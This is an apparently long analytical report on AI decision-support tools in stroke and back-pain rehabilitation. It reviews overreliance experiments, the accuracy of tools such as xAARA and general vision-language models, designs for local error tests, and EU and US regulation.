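*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* tested this with 455 people recruited online, who made eight personal finance decisions with AI advice. The AI gave one group no advice on two of the decisions. These participants believed it would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, but the researchers had picked the two decisions at random. The other group always got advice. Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

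| | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their own expertise highest (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention made self-rated experts more willing to accept advice. Everyone else became slightly less willing, though this drop was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups' responses was significant. The response did not differ in this way with people's actual accuracy, so it depended on how competent they felt.

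The paper's explanation is that weighing advice against one's own judgment is tiring, and that confident people welcome a break from it. Self-rated experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice (2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6). But by the paper's estimate, the reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points by which their acceptance was higher.

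The advice was always right, so the experiment shows that abstention can reduce under-reliance among confident people, but not how it affects overreliance. If they also became more willing to accept wrong advice, some of the benefit would disappear. If their acceptance of wrong outputs rose in the same proportion, from 38.2 to 53.3, the tool would have to withhold at least 28% of its wrong outputs (1 − 38.2 ÷ 53.3) to keep the number they accept from rising. A tool that withheld outputs at random, as this one did, would have to abstain in 28% of all cases, so it would also withhold 28% of its right outputs.

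Cohen and colleagues used their puzzle data to calculate the effect of the reverse arrangement, in which the AI's answer would have counted automatically whenever its most probable answer was far enough ahead of the next, and the person's answer would have counted otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5%. Most of the gain came from correct AI answers that people had rejected, though slightly more errors would have got through. But the calculation used existing answers, and nobody worked under this rule. The rule would also take the final decision on some cases away from the person, so the software would no longer be decision support.

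### Training people to be critical of AI

Training is supposed to teach users that AI makes mistakes and how to find them. The best test of whether trained professionals can find these mistakes is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial. Its 44 physicians in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

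Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Difference after adjustment (percentage points) |
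|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

If these averages cover all six cases and the errors did not lower scores on the three unaltered ones, scores on the altered cases were about 28 points lower. The effect was probably larger for physicians who consulted ChatGPT. So 20 hours of training did not stop wrong advice from lowering physicians' scores, even though they were free to ignore it.

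The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost even more points on the same cases. Nor did anyone diagnose the cases without AI, so some of the difference between the groups may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice harming the other. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a larger difference in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, but it could also mean that the good advice helped more.

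The 2026 trial of warnings has the same gap, since all 72 physicians had training in AI. So does *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another randomised trial in which all 60 participants had been trained. Without an untrained group, neither trial can show how much the training contributed to the way physicians used AI. The trial of warnings does suggest that training leaves room for improvement, because its physicians still gained from the coloured lights and the benchmark figure. Parasuraman and Manzey's earlier conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias still seems right if "prevent" means eliminate.

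### The evidence by type of user

An empty cell in the table means a search found no relevant experiment. The abstention experiment appears under laypeople because the researchers measured how expert the participants felt, not whether they had professional training.

| Safeguard | Experts | Novices | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Mixed. Step-by-step reasoning improved radiologists' accuracy, but they followed wrong diagnoses about as often as with little or no explanation. Explanations did not rescue clinicians from biased models, and written reasons made tutors easier to mislead. | | Mixed. They helped people correct errors on logic questions but had no clear effect on visual puzzles or fact-checking. |
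| Deciding first | No significant difference in physicians' overall scores. The effect on wrong outputs is unknown. | Residents took part in the same trial, without separate results. | Less overreliance than with simple explanations, mostly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. |
| Displayed confidence or warnings | Warnings from other models, with a benchmark figure, raised trained physicians' scores by 7.6 points. Therapists rejected fewer right outputs with a distance-based display. | With the distance-based display, a mixed group of students and other health workers rejected fewer right outputs but accepted as many wrong ones. | People followed high certainty more often even when it was no guide to accuracy. |
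| Withholding outputs | | | Self-rated experts accepted more right advice, and others slightly less. Nobody tested wrong advice. |
| Training in AI | Wrong advice still lowered trained physicians' scores. No trial had an untrained group. | | |

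## What do AI rehabilitation tools do now, who uses them, and how often do they err?

The best experimental tools for stroke assessment can now match therapists' scores on more than 90% of movements, at least where therapists agree with each other. General-purpose AI models do much worse. Nobody seems to have published how often either kind is wrong in everyday care, or how often users notice. The clearest example of AI physiotherapy in everyday use is for back pain, and reports on it cover waiting times and satisfaction but not errors.

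### How xAARA scores a movement

xAARA scores the tasks of the Action Research Arm Test from 0 to 3. Its developers at the University of Southern California describe it in *Enhancing Clinician Decision-Making via Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Expert Fusion for Stroke Rehabilitation*. Three cameras film the patient from one side, from above, and from the other side with a zoom on the hand. The software then works in five steps:

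1. It locates the patient's body, the hand and the object, and divides the movement into four phases: getting into position, grasping, moving the object and releasing it.
2. It cleans the tracking data and fills in gaps.
3. It describes the movement in three ways: the motion of the joints, the appearance of the video, and measurements such as joint angles and smoothness.
4. Many separate models use these descriptions to estimate how likely each score is.
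5. It combines the estimates into one score with a measure of uncertainty.

There are 692 models in all. Of these, 198 estimate the score for the whole task, 62 estimate scores for the phases, and 432 look for particular faults in the quality of the movement. To combine them, the software multiplies their probabilities:

probability of a score = product of the models' probabilities for it ÷ sum of these products over all four scores

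Suppose one model gives the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 5%, 15%, 50% and 30%, and another gives them 5%, 10%, 60% and 25%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each score and rescaling the results to total 100% gives a score of 2 a probability of 76%, higher than either model's estimate. The software leaves out models that give all four scores nearly equal probabilities. Multiplying makes sense if the models' errors are independent, but models trained on the same recordings probably share some errors.

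Finally, xAARA checks whether the task score fits the phase scores, whether the same pattern occurs in other patients, and whether the cameras captured enough evidence. A person reviews results that don't fit.

The developers tested xAARA on 788 exercises by 88 stroke survivors. Its score matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of them, so it was wrong about 46 times, mostly by confusing a 2 with a 3. If errors were spread evenly, a full test of 19 tasks would contain about one wrong score on average, and about two tests in three would contain at least one. Most of these errors would change a patient's total by only one point out of 57.

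The phase scores were right 81.3% of the time. A therapist might use them to check the task score, but the phase scores were wrong about three times as often as the task score.

### Is its confidence a good guide?

The developers report that xAARA reduced average uncertainty from 0.599 to 0.023, or by 96.1%, compared with a single model trained on ordinary clinical scores. Uncertainty is measured on a scale from 0 (all the probability on one score) to 1 (all four scores equally likely). It describes how the software spreads probability across the possible scores, not how often its estimates are right.

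xAARA's average uncertainty of 0.023 seems too low. If a tool has four possible scores and its probabilities are accurate, its average uncertainty can't be lower than its error rate. For example, a tool evenly split between two scores has an uncertainty of 0.5 and is wrong half the time. An uncertainty of 0.023 would therefore fit an error rate of at most 2.3%, but xAARA's was 5.8%. If both figures cover the same predictions, xAARA is overconfident, which matters because people follow confident outputs more readily.

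It also matters because xAARA is supposed to defer doubtful cases to the clinician. The developers put these at 14% to 18% of cases, but those are the shares of tasks and phases on which two human raters disagreed. A new patient won't have scores from two raters, so the software has to identify doubtful cases without them. The developers don't report how many of its errors were in cases it would have deferred.

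### What is a wrong score when therapists disagree?

Two physical therapists from a group of five independently scored each recording. Their scores differed on 124 of 904 tasks (13.7%) and on 18.1% of phases. The therapists could study each movement from several angles, so those who score a patient live may well disagree more often.

The developers kept the disputed cases out of the training data and analysed them separately, so the 94.2% figure seems to apply mainly to tasks on which the therapists agreed. On the disputed tasks, xAARA's score matched the first rater's 69% of the time and the second rater's 31% of the time, so its error rate was 31% or 69%, depending on which rater's score is treated as correct.

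Its error rate was zero if matching either rater counts as correct. The developers prefer this standard because an expert would defend either answer. But it is generous, because it accepts two of the four possible scores. Another way of combining the models met the standard just as well, although it nearly copied the second rater, matching that rater's scores 98% of the time.

Across all tasks, including those the two therapists scored differently, xAARA would match a single therapist's score about 88% of the time. The two therapists matched each other 86% of the time, so xAARA came about as close to a therapist as another therapist did. More than half of xAARA's mismatches with that single therapist would be on tasks the two therapists also scored differently.

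Such disagreement also makes counts of overreliance less certain in experiments that use one therapist's scores as the reference, such as the 2023 comparison of therapists and students. Researchers could avoid this by having several therapists score each video and reporting the disputed videos separately.

Tools also seem to be more accurate when they are trained on better reference scores. The same software reached 78.6% accuracy when trained on ordinary scores from a single clinician, and 87.4% when trained on the therapists' more detailed scores.

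### Four clinicians who saw the score first

The developers also asked four clinicians from outside the project to review 100 finished assessments each. The clinicians agreed with every score of 0 or 1, 98.8% of the 2s, and 67.0% of the 3s. All four said they would be willing to use the system.

This shows that experienced clinicians found most of the scores plausible, but not that they would catch errors when making the decision themselves. They saw xAARA's score before giving any score of their own, so their agreement could mean either that the score was right or that they had accepted a mistake. The developers don't say which of the 400 assessments were wrong. The clinicians did reject some scores, and one agreed with only 47% of the scores of 3, but some of the rejected scores may have been right.

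A review took 2.5 minutes per task on average. The therapists who produced the reference scores took 2.7 minutes, which included scoring each phase and rating movement quality. So a careful review saves almost no time over scoring the movement from scratch in the same detail. A clinic that bought such a tool to save time would do so mostly by checking less.

The study is also limited because it used recordings from a single session per patient in one setting, and the paper is a preprint that still contains some placeholder references. Its results show what a carefully built tool can do under good conditions, with three cameras and a supervised test.

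### General-purpose models do much worse

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. A clinic could use one without collecting its own training data, which would help in stroke rehabilitation, where recordings are scarce. Li, Kamalakannan and colleagues tested such models on videos of 51 stroke survivors and 29 healthy people (*The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding*, 2025).

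| Task | Result | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Name the activity, such as combing hair (640 videos) | 53.4% right, or 77.5% with reworded instructions | 13.4% for always naming the most common activity |
| Count the movements in a session (90 videos) | Counting errors of 65% or more for all 15 models | 63% for a method that never used the video |
| Score impairment on the Fugl-Meyer Assessment (899 videos) | Estimated totals nearly the same for mild and severe patients | About the same error as always answering 1 |

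The models could often recognise what a patient was doing but not how well they did it. One model's accuracy at recognising the activity rose by 24 points after the researchers rewrote the descriptions to match its own vocabulary, such as by calling a comb a "small rectangular object". The same wording did not help larger models from the same family.

When only one hand was moving, one of the better models reported movement in the still hand more than 60% of the time. This is a serious fault in stroke assessment because the therapist needs to know what the affected arm did. In another case, a severely impaired patient barely moved the arm, but the model reported that the movement had succeeded. Anyone watching would notice that error, but a therapist who reads only a summary of a home session might not.

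Li and colleagues got better results by cropping the videos around the hand, rewriting the instructions and smoothing the output. On two highly structured exercises, counting errors fell to about 20% for healthy people and mildly impaired patients. Errors remained larger for patients with moderate or severe impairment, whose movements are more irregular.

These models are now old, but newer ones still struggle in tests on healthy people. In *Can Vision Language Models Judge Action Quality?*, Monte e Freitas, Henriques and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro was 52% and 56% accurate at judging exercise form in two sets of videos, where guessing would give 50%. It did better on still images, at 60% compared with 43% for guessing. The models they tested tended to call movements correct whatever the video showed. This is probably the worst kind of error for a patient exercising alone,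 because the patient gets no sign that anything is wrong.

*FitAQA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 bodyweight exercises. GPT-5.5 detected 48.3% of the errors in form and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 80.6%. But the published figures imply that Gemini also flagged about 62% of correct movements as faulty, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5. Gemini therefore flagged more movements but was no better at telling good form from bad (d′ was about 0.57 for both models).

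Much of the difficulty is in seeing the movement. When Zheng and colleagues described the movement to GPT-5.5 in words, it detected 90.3% of the errors with almost no false alarms. General-purpose models may therefore become useful for assessment quite quickly if their vision improves, although results on healthy people doing squats may not hold for stroke patients.

### Feedback while the patient is moving

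xAARA scores a movement after it ends. A virtual coach for use at home would have to recognise compensation as it happens, so that the patient can correct it. Mesquita, Cóias and colleagues (2025), in *Frame-Level Real-Time Assessment of Stroke Rehabilitation Exercises from Video-Level Labeled Data*, worked on this with 18 stroke patients who performed five exercises, such as brushing their hair or putting on socks.

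Labeling every frame of a video by hand is slow, so Mesquita and colleagues first trained a model on labels for whole videos. They found the frames that most influenced its answer, treated them as examples of compensation, and used them to train a second model to judge single frames.

The performance measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher compensation score to a randomly chosen compensating movement than to a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best results were 0.73 for whole videos and 0.72 for single frames. Training on therapists' frame-by-frame labels gave 0.69, which was not significantly different.

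The tool's error rate depends on the threshold at which it flags a movement, so the AUC alone doesn't give it. Under the usual assumption that scores in both classes follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUC of 0.73 means the tool would misjudge about one movement in three even with a well-chosen threshold. Results varied widely between patients, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for whole videos, so for some patients the tool may have been little better than guessing.

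Real-time feedback also removes a safeguard included in most reliance experiments, where people form their own judgment before they see the AI's. The patient may change the movement as soon as the tool responds. If the feedback is wrong, the patient could practise a worse movement many times before a therapist sees it.

### Who would be using these tools?

xAARA and the tools in the reliance experiments described earlier are intended for therapists. Other people might also use such software, but the evidence about them is much more limited.

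Therapy assistants often supervise exercises that a therapist has planned. They know more about movement than laypeople but usually have less training than therapists. The 2025 stroke experiment did not report healthcare assistants separately, so it can't show how they respond to wrong outputs.

Patients and family carers would be the main users at home. *From Dyad to Triad* describes interviews in India with three stroke survivors and three relatives who cared for them. The interviewers asked about a patient whose doctor reported good progress but whom the machine scored at only 58 out of 100. Two survivors sided with the doctor. The third trusted the machine because he considered numbers more objective than a doctor's impression. All three said they would work harder whichever was right.

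A rehabilitation physician ran the interview and suspected that his presence had influenced the answers. "If I wasn't here, you'd say machine," he told the group. The group was too small to show how common either attitude is, but patients may defer to a doctor in the clinic and to the software at home.

Carers can also pass on a tool's mistakes. One stroke survivor with severe difficulty speaking wanted his family to explain the machine's feedback to him. A carer in this role interprets doubtful scores for the patient, but may have no more training in rehabilitation than the patient does.

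### AI physiotherapy without a therapist's decision

Parts of the British National Health Service (NHS) already let an AI app from Flok Health assess and treat patients directly, though for back pain, not stroke. More than 1,000 NHS staff referred themselves to it during pilots in 2023, according to NHS Lothian's *UK's first AI physio clinic trialled by NHS to tackle wait times* (2024).

A larger trial followed in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough in 2025. Under the contract notice on Find a Tender, the company would "fully manage" eligible patients for the local NHS trust. NHS Education for Scotland's *NHS Lothian Trial AI Digital Back Pain Clinic* (2026) calls the Scottish pilot an "autonomous pathway". No therapist needs to approve each recommendation, so this is not decision support in the usual sense.

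The app asks patients questions, such as how far they can reach, and then selects exercises that a physiotherapist has recorded on video. It alerts a physiotherapist if the answers are confusing or alarming. Its fixed questions can cover warning signs that a patient wouldn't think to mention in an open chat. But the app depends on patients understanding the questions and judging their own condition correctly.

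About 2,500 patients took part in the English trial, according to the BBC's *AI physio app halves wait list for back pain treatment*. The app assessed, treated and discharged 98% of them, while the other 2% needed or asked for a face-to-face appointment. Eighty percent of patients rated the app as at least equivalent to seeing someone in person, and waiting lists for back pain fell by 55%. Some of that fall may have had other causes. The NHS improvement programme GIRFT reports that waiting lists for muscle, bone and joint problems fell by 20% across a group of areas that included Cambridgeshire and Peterborough.

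These figures don't measure how often the app errs. If the app missed a serious condition and the patient didn't notice, that patient would count among the 98%. A low transfer rate could mean that the app gave good advice, or that patients and the app missed the same problems. Satisfaction doesn't show that the advice was good either, because laypeople also tend to rate weak medical answers highly.

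To find out, physiotherapists would have to examine a random sample of discharged patients without seeing the app's conclusions. Serious errors are presumably rare, so the sample would have to be large. If the physiotherapists examined 300 patients and found no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 25 people in a trial of this size.

To measure overreliance, researchers would also have to check whether patients followed recommendations that were wrong. The published accounts of the NHS service don't include this, and neither do the tests of xAARA, the vision-language models and the real-time system, which measured the software's accuracy but not how people responded to its mistakes.

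## What should a rehabilitation service require before it lets people use such a tool?

A service should first test how its own staff respond when the tool is wrong, and then limit what each type of user may decide with it. Good data support the first requirement, since wrong outputs have misled experienced therapists as well as students. Where to set the limits is mostly a matter of judgment, because there is little evidence about therapy assistants, patients and carers.

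The law won't settle what a service should require. For AI in medical devices, the EU's rules on human oversight don't apply until August 2028. Even then, the rules will require overseers to be competent but won't require anyone to measure whether those overseers catch errors.

### What could a wrong score do to a patient?

Suppose a patient gets a cup to the mouth by leaning the trunk instead of lifting the arm. The tool misses the compensation, the therapist accepts its score, and the patient moves on to a heavier cup. At 100 repetitions a day, the patient will practise the lean 700 times before the next weekly appointment. The habit may be hard to lose, and meanwhile the arm gets less of the practice it needs.

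Moving a patient to a harder exercise too early can do harm more quickly than keeping them on an easy one too long. Someone who can't yet control their trunk might fall if the tool recommends reaching while standing. A patient whom the tool wrongly flags for compensating may spend weeks on exercises that are too easy.

These are examples of what could go wrong, not measured rates of harm. A service could use them to sort decisions by how soon someone would notice a mistake and whether they could undo it. A fall can't be undone, but if a therapist uses a score only to follow progress, a one-point error out of 57 does little harm and the next assessment will probably correct it.

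### Who should decide what?

The division below is a judgment. The last column shows how much evidence there is about each type of user.

| User | May decide with the tool | Must pass on | Evidence about this user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced therapist | Scores and exercise plans | Doubtful scores that would change treatment | Small stroke experiments |
| New therapist | Scores, and exercise changes that a senior therapist approves | Scores changed to match the tool | Mostly from novices in other fields |
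| Assistant | How to run planned exercises, and when to stop | Any move to a harder exercise | No separate results |
| Patient or carer | When to practise, rest or stop | Pain, falls, and any advice to move to a harder exercise | Indirect, from students and from tasks outside rehabilitation |

Experienced therapists gave up very few right answers in the 2023 stroke experiment, but they accepted about half of the wrong outputs in the 2025 one, so a service should not let therapists skip the safeguards because of long experience. It seems reasonable to let these therapists decide on scores and exercises if they watch and score the movement before they see the AI output. When a score would decide something hard to reverse, such as discharge, a second therapist should score the video without seeing the AI output or the first therapist's score.

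When new therapists use the tool, a senior colleague should review every case where the therapist and the tool disagree, the cases where the therapist changed a score to match the tool, and a random sample of those where the two agreed from the start. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss overreliance, because a therapist who has accepted a wrong output no longer disagrees with it. The software must save the therapist's first score so that the reviewer can tell which scores were changed.

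An assistant could use the tool to count repetitions and watch for compensatory movements during exercises a therapist has planned. National professional bodies and regulators may set further limits, for example on which tasks a therapist can delegate. A service should check their standards before it assigns these roles.

Patients and carers need limits that a therapist sets in advance, such as which exercises are allowed and the heaviest load. They also need a way to reach a therapist without speaking. *From Dyad to Triad* reports that about 30% of stroke patients have aphasia, a language impairment. A helpline would be of little use to many of them, but a single large button might work. A patient with new stroke symptoms needs emergency help, whatever the tool shows.

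The wording of outputs may matter too. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians agreed with the AI more often when it gave instructions than when it presented information neutrally. It may therefore be safer to show a therapist "the trunk moved 12 cm" than "move to level 3". A patient probably can't make much use of the measurement, which is another reason to send advice about harder exercises to the therapist.

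For all of these users, a case should count as uncertain if the tool reports low confidence, the camera lost sight of the arm, or the user has doubts. Low confidence alone isn't a sufficient test, because a tool sometimes reports high confidence when it is wrong. If two therapists score an uncertain case independently and disagree, they shouldn't use the AI output as a tie-breaker, since the network may have learned only one therapist's habits. They could record both scores and repeat the assessment.

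### Building a local test

The service needs recordings of its own patients, scored by two therapists without AI. It uses the scores they agree on as reference answers and analyzes the disputed recordings separately. The service then runs the tool on the recordings and notes where the tool's output differs from the reference answers. This gives an estimate of the tool's error rate on the service's own patients and a collection of wrong outputs to use in the test.

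Real errors make a better test than invented ones, which may be too easy to reject. But the more accurate the tool is, the more work it takes to find them. xAARA, the most accurate stroke assessment tool described earlier, was wrong about 5.8% of the time. At that rate, a service would need about 170 recordings with agreed scores to find ten errors, or about 200 in total if therapists disagree on one in seven. If two therapists each spent 2.7 minutes per recording, as xAARA's did, scoring them all would take 18 hours of therapist time. Services that use the same tool could share this work, but the test would be less specific to each service.

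A manageable test might have 40 cases, ten with wrong outputs. That error rate is much higher than xAARA's, and participants may notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work. But at xAARA's rate, each person would have to judge about 170 cases to see ten errors, which would take almost three hours at a minute per case. Starting with several correct outputs and spreading the cases over a few sessions may make the errors less conspicuous.

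Everyone should first score all 40 cases without AI. A few weeks later, they should score them again, most of them with the AI output displayed as it would be in daily work. The gap matters because asking for an answer just before showing the output may itself reduce overreliance. A few cases should have no AI output the second time, to show how often people change their scores without it.

Participants should also have no more time than they would in the clinic. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, time limits lowered clinicians' performance when they worked without AI, but clinicians with AI made up the loss by relying on it. People who rely on a tool when they are rushed will probably also accept more of its errors.

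For each group of users, the service should report:

- accuracy alone and with the tool, separately for right and wrong outputs
- the share of right outputs accepted and the share of wrong outputs accepted
- the share of right answers abandoned when the output was wrong
- which errors got through, above all missed compensation

### Correcting for the extra errors

Overall accuracy in such a test is misleading because the service has put in more wrong outputs than people would normally meet. The remedy is to weight the results by the tool's real error rate. If a share *p* of its outputs is right in everyday use, then

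expected accuracy = p · (accuracy when the output is right) + (1 − p) · (accuracy when the output is wrong)

Suppose using the tool raises therapists' accuracy from 85% to 93% on cases where its output is right, and lowers it from 70% to 50% on cases where its output is wrong.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the tool | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
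| 10% | 83.5% | 88.7% | +5.2 |
| 25% (as in the test) | 81.3% | 82.3% | +1.0 |
| 40% | 79.0% | 75.8% | −3.2 |

The tool stops helping these therapists when it is wrong more than about 29% of the time, so a service needs its own estimate of the error rate. The developer's figure may come from patients who are easier to assess or from better cameras.

People may also be less alert when errors are rare, and so less accurate when the tool is wrong. If their accuracy after wrong outputs were 30% instead of 50%, a tool that was wrong 10% of the time would still raise overall accuracy by 3.2 points.

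Counting right scores treats all mistakes as equally bad. At an error rate of 10%, the tool in this example gains 7.2 right scores per 100 cases and loses 2. It does more harm than good if each lost score matters more than 3.6 times as much as each gained one. That could easily happen if the gains are single points on a progress chart and the losses are missed compensation in patients about to move to a harder exercise. No experiment can determine how much more a lost score matters than a gained one, so the service's therapists have to decide, preferably with patients and before seeing the results.

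### How many people does the test need?

Say a service wants to know whether its new therapists accept more wrong outputs than its experienced ones, and the true rates are 50% and 30%. It wants an 80% chance of finding a significant difference at the usual 5% level. If all decisions are independent, the number of wrong outputs that each group must judge is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.3 · 0.7 + 0.5 · 0.5) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

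The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

In practice, decisions by the same person are not independent. If each person judges *m* wrong outputs and the correlation between one person's decisions is ρ, the number must be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) · ρ

With ten wrong outputs per person and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9, so each group needs about 172 decisions, or 18 people. The correlation is a guess until someone measures it. Each group would need 14 people if it were 0.05 and 34 if it were 0.3.

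Adding more cases can't make up for having too few people. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.1, those answers give no more information than ten independent decisions, however many videos the person scores.

The table applies the same assumptions to three earlier experiments, combining all the versions of the tool that participants used.

| Experiment | People | Wrong outputs judged | Equivalent independent decisions | Chance of detecting 30% against 50% |
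|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists and students, stroke (2023) | 7 and 10 | 70 and 100 | 37 and 53 | About 50% |
| Therapists and mixed novices, stroke (2025) | 9 and 18 | 62 and 119 | 39 and 76 | About 57% |
| Tutors and online participants (2025) | 47 and 48 | 752 and 768 | About 300 each | Over 99% |

The stroke experiments had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points, which would matter in any clinic. Samples are larger elsewhere in medicine, at least in the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues included, which had a median of 86 participants. But only two of those studies measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice.

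Few services employ 18 new therapists, let alone 18 of each kind. The rest can pool results with other services that use the same tool, or test only whether it helps their own staff by comparing each person's answers with and without it. Eight therapists who each judged ten wrong outputs would still give a rough estimate of how often such therapists accept them. If they accepted 40%, the true rate would probably lie between 25% and 55%.

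A service can't use the test to decide which individuals may use the tool, because a therapist who accepts four of ten wrong outputs might have a true acceptance rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. It can better use the results to set rules for a whole group and to identify errors that everyone misses.

No evidence supports a particular pass mark. A service could reasonably require that weighted accuracy be higher with the tool than without it, and that no group accept most of the errors that would move a patient to a harder exercise too early. Software updates can change which errors a tool makes, so the service should repeat at least part of the test after each major update.

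### What will EU law require?

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, who use them professionally. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product, which is likely for software that scores patients to guide treatment. MedTech Europe, an industry association, wanted the high-risk requirements built into the existing device regulations instead, but lawmakers kept medical devices under the act (MedTech Europe, *AI Act deal lands*, 2026).

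The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice lowered physicians' scores even when they had been trained in AI.

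The clinic's own duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. A deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the logs that the system generates automatically for at least six months
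- tell staff and their representatives before introducing the system at work

The article doesn't say how to establish competence, but a local test is more informative than years of practice. Authority matters as well, because a new therapist whose manager expects scores to match the tool isn't really free to override it. The required logs may also leave out the therapist's first score, which is needed to work out later how often therapists gave up a right answer. A service should therefore require in its contract with the supplier that the tool record this score.

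These requirements do not yet bind clinics that use AI medical devices. In July 2026 the European Union amended the act so that they apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to other high-risk systems. The date for medical devices had been August 2027, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must still comply by 2 August 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the exemption also covers new units of a model that was already on the market. A private clinic could therefore buy a stroke assessment tool in 2029 that has never had to meet the oversight rules, so it is worth asking the supplier whether the tool meets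 them.

The act's definition of a deployer, as quoted by the German technology association VDE, excludes personal, non-professional activity, so people who use a tool in their private lives have no duties as deployers. This is reasonable, since stroke patients shouldn't have to keep logs, but it also means that an app a family buys for itself may have no competent overseer. If a clinic supplies the app as part of treatment, the clinic is probably still the deployer and has to decide who oversees its use.

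### What do the US rules say?

The US rules depend on whether software counts as a medical device. Under guidance that the Food and Drug Administration issued in January, FDA (2026), decision support software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors or laboratory tests.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
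3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it.

Software that gives recommendations to patients or carers can't meet the third condition, so the FDA treats it as a device. The guidance also counts any image that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image. A tool that scores a stroke patient's movement from video therefore seems to fail the first condition, which would make it a device even when the user is an experienced therapist.

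The type of user matters more for software that works from written findings. In one FDA example, software reads the history and documented findings of a patient with chronic low back pain and recommends a single care pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgical spine specialist. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for this software as long as a professional reviews the recommendation. It intends to oversee software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury, because the patient may need treatment at once.

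By analogy, software that suggested stroke exercises from scores a therapist typed in might not be covered by the device rules. Results from a legally marketed device generally count as medical information too. So a camera-based tool's wrong score could pass into exercise software that the FDA doesn't oversee, and the therapist would see a recommendation that looked well founded.

The fourth condition depends on professionals checking the recommendations they are able to check. They may not do so if, like the laypeople in the fact-checking experiment, they look at less of the evidence when they have an explanation.

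For use at home, the line between lenient and strict treatment is close to the one in the table of users above. Under a separate policy, the FDA doesn't enforce device rules for software that uses video and games to motivate patients to do physical therapy exercises at home. It concentrates on software that could put patients at risk if it failed to work as intended, according to the FDA's *Step 7*. An app that encourages a patient to do the exercises a therapist chose therefore probably gets lenient treatment, but one that judges the movement and makes the exercise harder probably doesn't.

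An earlier draft of the FDA's decision support guidance exempted some low-risk tools for patients and carers from enforcement, but the FDA left the exemption out of the final version in 2022, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). The guidance is non-binding, and it covers which products count as devices, not which clinic staff should use them.

### Should patients use these tools where there is no therapist?

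The case for restricting lay use is that patients and carers are the least likely to notice a mistake. If they miss one at home, it may be days before anyone else sees it, whereas a therapist who accepts a wrong score in the clinic will see the patient again and have another chance to catch it.

The case against letting only therapists use the tool is that many patients have no therapist. *From Dyad to Triad* reports that India has about one physiotherapist for every 28,000 people, and that only 40% of stroke survivors there reach rehabilitation services. A therapist-only rule would leave the other 60% with neither the tool nor therapy. Because these patients will never see a therapist, the relevant question is whether they recover better with a fallible tool than with nothing, not whether they make more mistakes than a therapist would.

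Finding out whether the tool helps patients recover takes a trial that measures recovery, because acceptance rates don't show this. The result could depend on why the tool helps. If most of the benefit comes from practising more, software that counts repetitions and encourages the patient would provide it without judging the movement. If the benefit comes from correcting the movement, accurate feedback is crucial, and the real-time system described earlier would misjudge roughly one movement in three.

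Partial supervision is also possible. xAARA's reviewers took 2.5 minutes per movement. At that speed, a therapist could check one recorded movement from each of 24 patients in an hour. This would catch a patient who had spent the week leaning during the exercise, though it is no substitute for treatment. Here too, the therapist should watch the video before looking at the score.

It seems better to restrict what the tool may decide than who may use it. Where therapists are available, requiring one to approve harder exercises causes a short delay. Where they aren't, I would still let patients use the tool for seated arm exercises at a fixed difficulty, with a health worker checking at the start that these are safe. I would not let it recommend standing exercises or heavier loads there, because a single wrong recommendation could injure someone who has nobody nearby to treat them.

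 Software for such places should keep those exercises locked until someone with training has watched the patient try them.
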